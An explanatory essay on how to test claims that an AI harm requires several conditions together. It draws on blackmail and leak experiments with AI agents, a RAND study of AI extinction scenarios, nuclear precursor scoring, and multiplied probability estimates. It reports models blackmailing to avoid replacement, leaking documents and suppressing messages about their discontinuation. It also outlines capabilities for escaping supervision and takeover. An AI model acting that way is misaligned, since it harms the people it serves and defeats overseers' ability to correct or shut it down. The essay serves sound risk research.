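An experimenter who starts with both conditions and removes one at a time never tests the version with neither. If the rate stays at 80% each time, the experimenter may conclude that neither condition matters, when either one is enough to produce that rate. Only the version with neither condition can distinguish these two possibilities.

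In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models as email-handling agents in fictional companies. According to VentureBeat, leading models that faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict over goals used blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs. Some still did so when the researchers told them their replacement would have the same goals, which removed the conflict. This refutes the claim that blackmail requires both conditions.

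In a different scenario, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time because of a conflict of goals, without any threat of replacement. VentureBeat reports that either factor alone was enough to trigger harmful behaviour. That is true of harmful behaviour in general, but the evidence for the conflict alone comes from leaks and does not show that it leads to blackmail.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an experiment by Gomez in which two models produced coercive messages with neither a conflict of goals nor an imminent threat to their autonomy. This counts against the weaker claim that such behaviour needs at least one of the two conditions, as well as the original claim.

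Varying two conditions does not test the conditions that every version shares. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Anthropic's researchers deliberately limited the models' options and forced a choice between failure and harm. The researchers expected that models in real use would often find another option. The lack of alternatives may therefore be another necessary condition, and testing this would require versions with a harmless option.

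Together, a stated goal and a threat of replacement are not sufficient for harm either. *TrustMI* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario with both conditions on six openly available models. One model took the harmful action in 76% of runs. The other five never did, so removing a condition from their runs cannot show whether it is necessary.

Researchers also shouldn't treat a comparison as an experiment if they didn't set the condition themselves. Anthropic's Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that the scenario was a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so some feature of a run might have affected both the belief and the blackmail. We therefore can't put the two rates into the formula for PN.

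A model's written reasons don't reliably show which condition mattered. *Thought Branches* (2025) took the reasoning that models wrote before deciding whether to blackmail and repeatedly regenerated it from a chosen sentence onwards. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The threat of replacement may still have influenced the models, since the experiment changed what they wrote and left the threat in place.

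### Experiments with many conditions

A full factorial experiment needs 16 versions for four conditions and 4,096 for twelve. Researchers can instead run a carefully chosen fraction of them. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding tool with a design of eight versions, plus three extra. Such a design separates the effect of each component from the joint effects of pairs, but it cannot fully separate the pairs from one another, so a joint effect of A and B looks the same as one of C and D. For a claim about one pair, it is safer to run all four combinations of that pair.

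In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues chose combinations of factors at random instead. Working mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, they varied 12 factors in 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. The factors included a threat to the AI, a conflict of goals, human oversight and the date. They measured "unsanctioned" behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI.

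Giving the model a goal or creating a conflict increased such behaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Threats had less consistent effects. These results help to identify which factors matter, but they don't test whether harm requires several factors at once. The main statistical model adds up the separate effects of the factors and has no term for two of them acting together. It also never predicts a rate of exactly zero, so it cannot identify a strictly necessary condition. Researchers could use the published transcripts to compare the four combinations of threat and conflict directly.

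One result suggests that a conflict of goals may be close to necessary for an unsanctioned action. In a scenario about buying computer chips, recent Claude models almost never took the action without such a conflict. But the action was failing to send an email that the user had requested, which is hardly a harm. The models often asked the user for clarification first, and Järviniemi and colleagues think there may be a benign explanation.

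Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about a mistake that is easy to make when the harm is rare. Suppose researchers build a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model, and no harm occurs. They adjust the wording repeatedly until harm occurs, then remove the threat and find that the harm becomes less frequent. Part of the drop would probably have happened whatever they removed, because they had selected the wording that happened to work best with the threat in place. To reduce this bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models.

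### Searching for the smallest change that prevents a crash

If several paths lead to the same harm, removing any one condition may not prevent it. Research on simulated cars offers a way to search for combinations to remove. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, looked for the smallest sets of obstacles that are enough to make a car crash. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* adds a search for the smallest sets whose removal prevents the crash.

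In the paper's example, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause this crash when all the others are gone, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. If these are the only two paths, we can write:

crash into 6 = 5 and 6 and (1 or 3)

Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 then plays the same role. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, even though those two obstacles alone could not cause it. The paper calls the pair a "necessary explanation", but neither obstacle is a necessary condition. The crash happens only if at least one of the two is present.

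According to the formula, removing obstacle 5 would also prevent the crash. Researchers still have to simulate the removal, because without that obstacle the car may take a different route and hit something else. The method counts a crash as prevented if the car no longer fails in the same way, so a crash into another obstacle could count as a success. An engineer who wants a safe drive should check for any crash.

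With 19 obstacles there are more than 500,000 possible sets to remove, so the program starts by removing random sets. It gives an obstacle a high score if removing a small set that includes it changes the outcome. It then removes obstacles in order of their scores until the outcome changes, and puts back any that turn out not to matter. On one difficult track, this method took 2,305 simulated drives, compared with 3,169 for a search that tried every set in order of size. On an easier track it took 66 instead of 300.

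King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026) presents the earlier work as a way to explain why self-driving cars crash, but so far the researchers have tested these methods only on simulated cars with stationary obstacles. They also assume that the same scene always produces the same drive, so one simulation is enough to test each removal.

Investigators could apply the same kind of search to an AI agent by removing emails, permissions or instructions instead of obstacles. But an agent may act differently each time, so investigators would have to repeat every test. At 15 runs per removal, even a search as short as the one on the easier track would take about 1,000 runs.

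## Testing claims about harms that have never happened

Nobody can calculate the necessity consistency of a condition for human extinction, because there are no cases to count and the figure would be 0/0. The but-for test cannot be applied either, because it starts from an incident that has happened.

Years without a harm are weak evidence about which conditions the harm requires. Suppose someone claims that an AI could cause extinction only if it could keep running without human maintainers. We should expect humanity to survive this year if the claim is true, but also if it is false and the harm is rare or not yet possible.

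Investigators can still look for a scenario in which the harm occurs without the condition, and test individual steps in the argument. They can also study precursors, events in which part of a path to the harm occurred but something stopped the rest.

### The RAND extinction study

Vermeer's team at RAND, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is, as Vermeer put it in Scientific American, "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. A single such scenario would refute the hypothesis, and the team tried to describe one. It asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

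| Scenario | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Some people would survive even if every weapon were used |
| Engineered pathogens | Not shown to be a likely extinction risk, but not ruled out | Communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | A true extinction threat | The work would have to escape international monitoring |

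According to The Sociable, the study describes the climate scenario as "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but adds that it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in it. The hypothesis also includes the word "conclusively", so a scenario that only might cause extinction does not refute it. Even if the hypothesis survived testing, that would not prove that AI cannot cause extinction.

The same work produced the study's claim that an AI would need all four of the capabilities it lists (the objective, physical control, persuasion with concealment, and survival without humans) to cause extinction. The team identified these capabilities while analysing its scenarios, so the scenarios cannot independently test the list. The nuclear scenario did not reach extinction, so at most two of the three scenarios show what extinction would require.

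### Searching for a scenario without the condition

A proper test starts from the list and looks for a new scenario that lacks one of its items:

1. Fix the outcome and the wording of the condition, and say when the condition has to hold.
2. Assume that the AI lacks the condition and cannot gain it.
3. Describe the most plausible route to the harm and divide it into steps.
4. For each step, write down what would block it: a law of nature, a present-day limit that could change, or nothing known.
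5. Give the task to people who did not write the list, and record how widely they searched.

If a route to the harm lacks one of the conditions and every step is possible, that condition is not strictly necessary, however unlikely the route is. If only a present-day limit blocks one of the steps, the condition may be necessary now but not later. A search that finds no such route gives the claim some support, and how much depends on who searched and where. For harms on this scale, the searchers should not publish a detailed route. They need only report which condition it lacked and which steps remain in doubt.

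Some steps depend on how people would react, which a written scenario has to assume. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, including Vermeer, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response. An exercise like this can show that officials would hesitate where a scenario has them act at once, but it is not evidence of what an AI could do.

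For each of RAND's four capabilities, a searcher can ask three questions:

| Capability | Is it needed in every path? | Could people or other systems supply it? | Could the AI gain it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | In the scenarios examined, some actor needs it | Yes, a person could have the objective | Yes, through new instructions or training |
| Control of physical systems | Probably, in some form | Yes, people could operate the systems | Yes, if people connect it to more machinery |
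| Persuasion and concealment | Doubtful if people help willingly | Partly, through human accomplices | Yes, as models improve |
| Survival without humans | Doubtful if the harm continues by itself | Yes, other machines could do the maintenance | Yes, with better robots |

The study found extinction implausible in all three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". But that actor could be a person using an AI as a tool, and the plan could then succeed even though the AI lacked the objective. This refutes the claim if the outcome means extinction with the help of AI, but not if it means extinction by an AI acting for itself. Vermeer's article is about a "hypothetical superevil AI", which suggests the second meaning. A searcher also has to consider accidents, because Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which leaves open whether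 some other scenario could.

The second and third capabilities can partly replace each other. For the pathogen scenario, The Sociable reports that an AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots:

physical capability = human help or capable robots

The AI could do without persuasion if it had enough robots, or without robots if it had enough human help. It might have to hide its actions in either case, so a tester should separate persuasion from concealment, which RAND's list combines. Robots could also supply the fourth capability by maintaining power stations and data centres. In another paper, RAND researchers examine how robotics and advanced AI are converging, and the risk to national security if robots controlled by very capable AI spread widely. An AI that lacks physical abilities today may therefore soon gain them.

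The study contains a reason to doubt that the fourth capability is necessary. Vermeer argues that an AI would have to keep working after society collapsed, because killing the last survivors would require further action. But The Sociable quotes the study's warning that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to natural catastrophes, so the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived. Humanity could then die out even if the AI stopped working soon after the collapse. In the climate scenario, too, the heating could continue long after the AI had stopped. The fourth capability is necessary only if the definition of the outcome excludes such delayed extinctions, or if the AI has to prevent a recovery.

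The study also notes that an actor might combine several methods, and each would then have to achieve less. A condition that is necessary in every scenario on its own may therefore be unnecessary when two scenarios occur together.

### If loss of control came first

Critics of the study argue that an AI could first take control of society without killing many people. One of their examples is the Netherlands, a country of about nine million that surrendered in May 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed roughly a thousand people. Once in control, an AI would have access to physical systems, little need to hide and no deadline. It could then cause extinction by any means available, including ones RAND did not examine. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) describes a fast version of this scenario, in which a rogue AI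 disempowers humanity, and a more gradual one.

This argument does not necessarily refute RAND's list. An AI that had taken control might have gained all four capabilities by the time it caused extinction, and the claim that extinction requires all four would still be true. But the list would then be much less reassuring, because an AI's lack of one capability would rule out extinction only if the AI could not gain that capability along the way. A tester should therefore ask whether the capabilities are needed at the start or only by the end.

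The critics' argument also depends on how an AI would take control. Taking control has its own conditions, and some of them, such as deceiving people, may be the same as RAND's. The Dutch example doesn't settle this, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded.

In fairness to RAND, its study covers only the death of every human being and sets aside lesser catastrophes, including the collapse of society. A takeover that left people alive would not contradict its findings. Vermeer describes a nuclear war started by AI as cataclysmic even though it would probably leave survivors.

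They also did not rule out extinction. Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all, and considers an AI with all four capabilities plausible. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous, and have observed that it can scheme and deceive.

Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development over a highly uncertain catastrophe, and recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. Each of the last three would make one of the scenarios harder for any actor, human or AI, to carry out, so they would be useful even if the list of four capabilities is wrong.

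### Whether a condition holds and whether it is necessary

People often argue that a harm cannot happen yet because it requires an ability that no AI has. A capability evaluation tests whether any AI has the ability, but not whether the harm requires it.

For example, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to become much better at making long-term plans on its own, concealing what it does, escaping supervision, reaching systems in the real world and preventing people from switching it off. Evaluators can measure each of these abilities, but we still would not know whether loss of control requires all five, or only two of them and a careless operator. Axios added that some AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

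OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks that test how well AI agents interpret raw experimental data. Failing all 100 would show that a model lacks this ability, but neither that result nor a perfect score would show whether a dangerous project needs an AI that has it, because a person might interpret the data instead.

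The two answers together determine how much protection a missing ability gives:

| | The harm requires the ability | The harm does not require it |
|---|---|---|
| AI lacks the ability today | The harm cannot happen yet, but each new model needs a new test | The harm may already be possible |
| AI has the ability today | Only other missing conditions can prevent the harm | The ability was never a safeguard |

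### Trials with novices in the laboratory

Researchers can test one supposed condition for harm, that a novice needs hands-on skill to do dangerous biological work. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argued that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of this barrier to novices.

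By early 2025, AI models were beating experts on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The result showed that the model had knowledge, but not that a novice could use it in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. Earlier studies of hands-on work had been rare, short or limited to at most ten people. The 153 participants in this trial had little laboratory experience and were given up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that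 modelled part of a virology workflow. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but among all participants the difference was not statistically significant for any single task. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated chance of success on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

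Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it did not show that AI help was useless.

The nine people who succeeded, including five who had no AI, refute the claim that nobody can complete these tasks without substantial previous training. They don't refute the claim that the tasks require hands-on skill, because they may have acquired that skill during the eight weeks. The laboratory also supplied equipment and materials, and the tasks were separate and partly simplified. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could have completed a whole project on their own.

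The AI group had plenty of information, but some of it was wrong, so the low success rate is weaker evidence than it seemed that skill was the main barrier. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the records of one task that required a correct plan as well as laboratory work. Under the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had passed the planning stage and 12 of them finished, a success rate of 21%. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used a plan that could have worked in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate for the laboratory work was 41%.

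We can't tell how the others would have done with a correct plan. The 29 may have been more careful people who would have done better at the bench anyway. But wrong advice clearly accounts for some of the failures that observers had blamed on a lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. The trial's estimate therefore applies to mid-2025 models, and a new trial could find a larger effect.

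Researchers could use a harmless task to test whether success requires both a correct plan and hands-on training. They would give some volunteers a plan known to be correct, some hands-on training, some both and some neither. If people with only the plan succeeded, training would not be necessary for that task.

### How nuclear regulators score near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a long-running programme for studying events that could have severely damaged a reactor core "if additional failures had occurred" (NRC, 1999). Analysts match the failures that did occur to accident sequences in a risk model, then calculate how likely the rest of each sequence was. A 1978 review recommended that the agency make more use of operating experience, and the inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island reached a similar conclusion.

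The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Reviewers screen roughly 100 to 200 event reports from nuclear plants each year and drop about 85% of them. Analysts examine the rest, using a detailed model of the plant if necessary. A second analyst checks every evaluation, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any event that counts as a precursor.

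The score depends on what happened:

- If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the probability of core damage given that event.
- If equipment was broken or degraded but nothing started an accident, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over the period when the equipment was unavailable.

An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the score is at least one in a thousand. If both kinds of score apply, the NRC uses the higher one.

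Analysts look especially for failures that overlapped. In one of the NRC's examples, an emergency generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it had not been able to run since its last successful test. The other generator was out of service for maintenance for five days of that month, so neither was available on those days, although nobody knew it at the time.

We can work out a score with invented numbers. Suppose the chance of losing outside power during the five days was 1 in 10,000. If power failed, the chance of core damage would be 0.5 with no generator, compared with 0.001 in normal conditions. The increase is

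0.0001 × (0.5 − 0.001) ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 20,000. The event is a precursor but not a significant one, even though nothing visible happened at the plant.

The scores can be very high. In 1975, an engineer at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that disabled safety systems. The NRC puts the probability of core damage in that event at 0.4. In a later review of a decade of reports, the NRC counted 138 precursors. It identified the last significant one as Davis-Besse in 2002, where several safety problems existed at once.

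The method can uncover a path that a list leaves out, because analysts revise the model when a real event does not fit it. But a score still depends on the model, and the method cannot reveal a path that is missing from both the model and the record. The NRC therefore calls the programme "a partial check" on the accident scenarios that risk models predict.

### What a precursor record for AI would contain

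An AI version would rank events by how close they came to serious harm, not by the damage they did. An agent that deletes a customer's files has caused a real loss but may have come nowhere near anything worse. Another agent might gain access to a power grid's controls in a test and not use it. The second event deserves more attention even though nobody lost anything.

| What to record | Invented example |
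|---|---|
| The harm in question and the path to it | Loss of control, through an agent copying itself to outside computers |
| The steps that occurred | The agent obtained a password it was not meant to have |
| Conditions thought necessary that were absent | Nobody had instructed or deceived anyone |
| Safeguards that failed, and for how long | Monitoring had missed one tool for 12 days |
| Other safeguards unavailable at the same time | The person who reviews alerts was away for three of those days |
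| What stopped the sequence | The password had expired |
| What else would have had to fail | The network block on outgoing copies |
| Model, version, tools and permissions | Enough detail to re-run the event |

The third row is the most useful for testing a claim that harm requires several conditions at once. Suppose someone claims that an AI can gain control of physical systems only by deceiving people, and a record describes engineers who knowingly gave an agent that control. The event refutes the claim about that one link, even though no catastrophe followed. The row on what stopped the sequence helps distinguish a working safeguard from luck. For example, an expired password that stopped the sequence counts as a safeguard only if someone makes sure that passwords expire.

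Records also need to show which conditions occurred together. If one AI deceives its testers, a second controls machinery and a third runs for weeks without maintenance, each event is evidence that one of the conditions can be met. The three events don't show that any single system has all three abilities, although separate systems might combine theirs.

The probabilities would be much less reliable than the NRC's. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail because those parts stay much the same for years, whereas a new model can change an agent's behaviour overnight. Failures may also be linked, because an attacker who finds one safeguard switched off can choose that moment to attack the next. An AI regulator could begin by recording how many independent safeguards remained, and give a range of probabilities only where tests of those safeguards support one.

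## Multiplying the probabilities of several conditions

The score for the two broken generators was a product of two numbers: the chance of losing outside power, and the added chance of core damage if that happened. People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe often multiply a longer list of probabilities, usually without failure statistics for any of them. The chain rule says when this is valid:

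P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. A happens in 600 of them, B happens in 450 of those 600, and C happens in 378 of those 450. The rule gives

600/1,000 × 450/600 × 378/450 = 378/1,000

The middle figures cancel, so the rule is exact whatever the numbers are, even if the conditions are not independent. But each factor must be a share of the futures still left, and people go wrong by using shares of all futures instead. Suppose B and C, like A, each happen in 600 of all 1,000 futures. Someone who multiplies 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 gets 21.6%, but the right answer is 37.8%.

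If the harm requires all the conditions but might not occur even when they all hold, the product of their probabilities is an upper bound on the probability of the harm. If the conditions together are enough to cause the harm, but it could also happen in other ways, the product is a lower bound. For RAND's four capabilities, the product would be an upper bound on the risk of extinction from AI, provided that the list is correct.

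### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. These are the "advanced agents" in the table, where each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

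| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building advanced agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Agents that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed agents seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
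| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith tried to make the later figures conditional. He gives premise 4 a probability of 65% because, if premises 2 and 3 are true, people are probably building dangerous systems that somebody will be tempted to deploy. He leaves the other 35% largely because he hopes smaller accidents would already have made people more careful.

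The result is a lower bound, since such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Carlsmith suggested adding a percentage point or two for this. Low values for every premise gave a result of about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

A staged estimate also needs updating when a stage is settled. Someone who now regards the first two premises as certain, but keeps Carlsmith's other four figures, gets 9.9%.

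### The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

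Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about AI, used this case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability. He described three mistakes.

The first is a reluctance to give probabilities near 1. For the markets to be right, Trump's chances at the last two stages had to be something like 80% and 90%, which would have sounded overconfident. The effect grows with the number of stages. Suppose somebody splits an event with a 90% chance of happening into 24 stages. The stages need an average probability of 99.6%, but a cautious person who gives each one 95% ends up with 29% for the event.

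The second mistake is failing to update on the earlier stages having come true. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, instead of a Trump who had already got through four stages. Knowing that the probabilities should be conditional doesn't fully fix this, because people adjust their estimates less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

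Third, people treat optional stages as required. Silver's last stage was a contest at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out. Carlsmith's second premise may be optional too, since somebody might build advanced agents out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives.

The Trump case is weaker evidence than it first appears. A single nomination cannot show that 2% was a bad forecast, and Arbital accepts that a low figure might have been reasonable in advance. The markets' 75% also reflected what bettors knew by late March, including how comfortably Trump had won. A forecast made in August for "Trump passes four stages" also has to cover cases where he barely passes them. Still, the rise from 25% to 75% is so large that these details are unlikely to explain all of it.

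Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the same charge against Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. To guard against it, Carlsmith had restated the argument with only three premises. Soares gave his own figures for these:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced agents become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
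| Dangerous ones disempower humanity, causing an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares thought that even 77% was probably too low, because he had not fully allowed for the fallacy and because some catastrophes would not quite fit the three premises. But both men used the same three stages, so the number of stages cannot explain the gap between their estimates. As Soares said, they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe and how easily a dangerous system could win.

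### The size of the dependence error

Suppose a catastrophe needs six conditions, each with a probability of 0.6. If they are independent, the probability that all six hold is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

Now suppose there are two kinds of world, and we don't know which kind we live in. In careless worlds each condition has a probability of 0.9, and in careful worlds 0.3. If the two kinds are equally likely, each condition still has an average probability of 0.6. But the probability of all six is

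0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 26.6%

The chain rule gives the same answer one stage at a time:

| Stage | Probability on its own | Probability given the earlier stages | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 45.0% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 37.8% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 33.2% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.89 | 29.6% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 26.6% |

Each condition that is met is evidence that we live in a careless world. The probability that we do rises from 50% to 75% after one condition is met and 90% after two, so the later conditions become much more likely than they first seemed. Using 0.6 for every condition therefore understates the risk almost sixfold. Partly correcting for this by raising the later figures to 0.7 gives 10%, which is still less than half the right answer.

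Dependence can also make a catastrophe less likely. If $1 trillion of damage frightened governments into banning dangerous systems, premise 4 coming true could make premise 5 less likely.

### What the reviewers' estimates show

Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for its six stages. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of stages, reviewers who gave a high probability for one stage also tended to give a high probability for the other.

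If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, and all were independent, there would be only a 0.4% chance of so few negative ones. But the 15 correlations come from the same reviewers' figures, so they are not independent. Soares also gave only three figures where the calculation needed six, so it split two of his into equal parts. This made him appear very confident at each of those stages and probably strengthened the correlations.

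Even a reliable correlation between the reviewers' estimates for different stages would not show that the stages depend on one another. If ten people estimated the chance of rain in Lima tomorrow and the chance that a certain train in Oslo will be late, and the more pessimistic gave higher figures for both, their answers would be correlated even though the rain has no effect on the train. The reviewers were also estimating the probability of each stage conditional on the earlier ones, and the correlations don't show whether any of them had adjusted enough for those earlier stages.

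The pattern matters when combining the reviewers' views. Suppose one reviewer gives each of the six stages 0.9 and another gives each 0.3. If we average their figures for each stage and then multiply, we get 4.7%. If we multiply each reviewer's figures first and then average the results, we get 26.6%. The second method is right if we think the reviewers are equally likely to be correct, because each stage that comes true is a reason to trust the first reviewer more.

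### Replies to the charge

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying probabilities doesn't by itself make an estimate wrong. A long list of conditions isn't evidence of a mistake either, because some outcomes do require many conditions. A critic has to identify a probability that is too low or a condition that isn't necessary.

Jeff Kaufman made this kind of reply in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had estimated in stages the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death, would lead to their revival. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional. For example, the chance of the cryonics company going out of business covered only futures in which society had not already collapsed. He also saw just one main path to revival, with no likely alternatives. But he conceded that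 it is really hard to imagine several surprises and fully absorb them, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Kaufman also pointed out that two examples cannot show whether the method usually helps or hurts. Businesses routinely use it to predict how many people who begin the steps towards a purchase will complete it. They estimate the rate for each step and multiply, which according to Kaufman works much better than guessing the overall rate. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgement Project, who recalled in a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page that the top forecasters in that research project used the method constantly.

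These successes only partly carry over to AI. A shop can measure what share of the customers who reach the payment page go on to pay. That figure is already conditional because it excludes customers who left earlier. Nobody can observe a sample of worlds that passed Carlsmith's first four stages, so forecasters have to imagine such worlds when they estimate the fifth, and Yudkowsky expects them to fail at this.

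Carlsmith answers that an argument with few premises can hide how many conditions it requires. Someone who makes a single estimate of the probability that AI will disempower humanity may not notice that this requires a failure to respond to early accidents. Carlsmith adds that finding a bias in one method does not show that another method is better.

A more recent dispute shows how the second mistake can survive a sincere attempt to avoid it. In *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave five ways to avoid catastrophe, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

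- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- More sophisticated methods make them safe (70%).
- Near misses lead people to shut the dangerous systems down (60%).
- The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, saying the figures were explicitly conditional. The rebuttal, *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, answers that people can still commit the fallacy when they say they are conditioning on the earlier stages.

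The third figure should reflect that if ordinary training has failed, the problem is harder than the blogger expected, so other methods are also less likely to work. If their chance of success fell from 70% to 50%, the result would rise to 4.3%. If the chance of a shutdown also fell, from 60% to 40%, the result would be 6.5%. The blogger may have already allowed for this, but it is impossible to tell from the figures alone.

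The review also notes that even with a 90% chance of things going wrong at each of the five stages, the chance of all five going wrong is only 59%. A commenter objected that mistakes in the five figures would be correlated. That objection is right if the 90% figures ignore the earlier stages. But if each figure assumes that the earlier stages have already gone wrong, the 59% already includes the correlation. To be 90% sure of catastrophe by this path, someone would need to assign an average of about 98% to each stage.

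### Lists joined by "or"

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach with Soares's. Carlsmith uses a conjunctive model, in which disaster requires every condition to hold, so it is at most as likely as the least likely condition. Soares uses a disjunctive model, in which any one of many separate failures is enough for disaster, so it is at least as likely as the most likely failure.

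We can turn either kind of model (conjunctive or disjunctive) into the other by modeling survival instead of disaster. If disaster requires A, B and C, then survival requires only that at least one of them not happen. We therefore learn little about the size of a risk from calling it "conjunctive", because the size depends on the probabilities.

Listing alternative routes to disaster can inflate a risk estimate, just as listing required stages can shrink one. Suppose there are six routes, each with a probability of 0.4. Adding the probabilities gives 240%, which is impossible. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95%. But suppose each route has a probability of 0.1 in half of possible worlds and 0.7 in the other half, and the routes are independent within each half. The average is still 0.4, but the chance of at least one disaster falls to 73%,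 so assuming full independence would overstate the risk.

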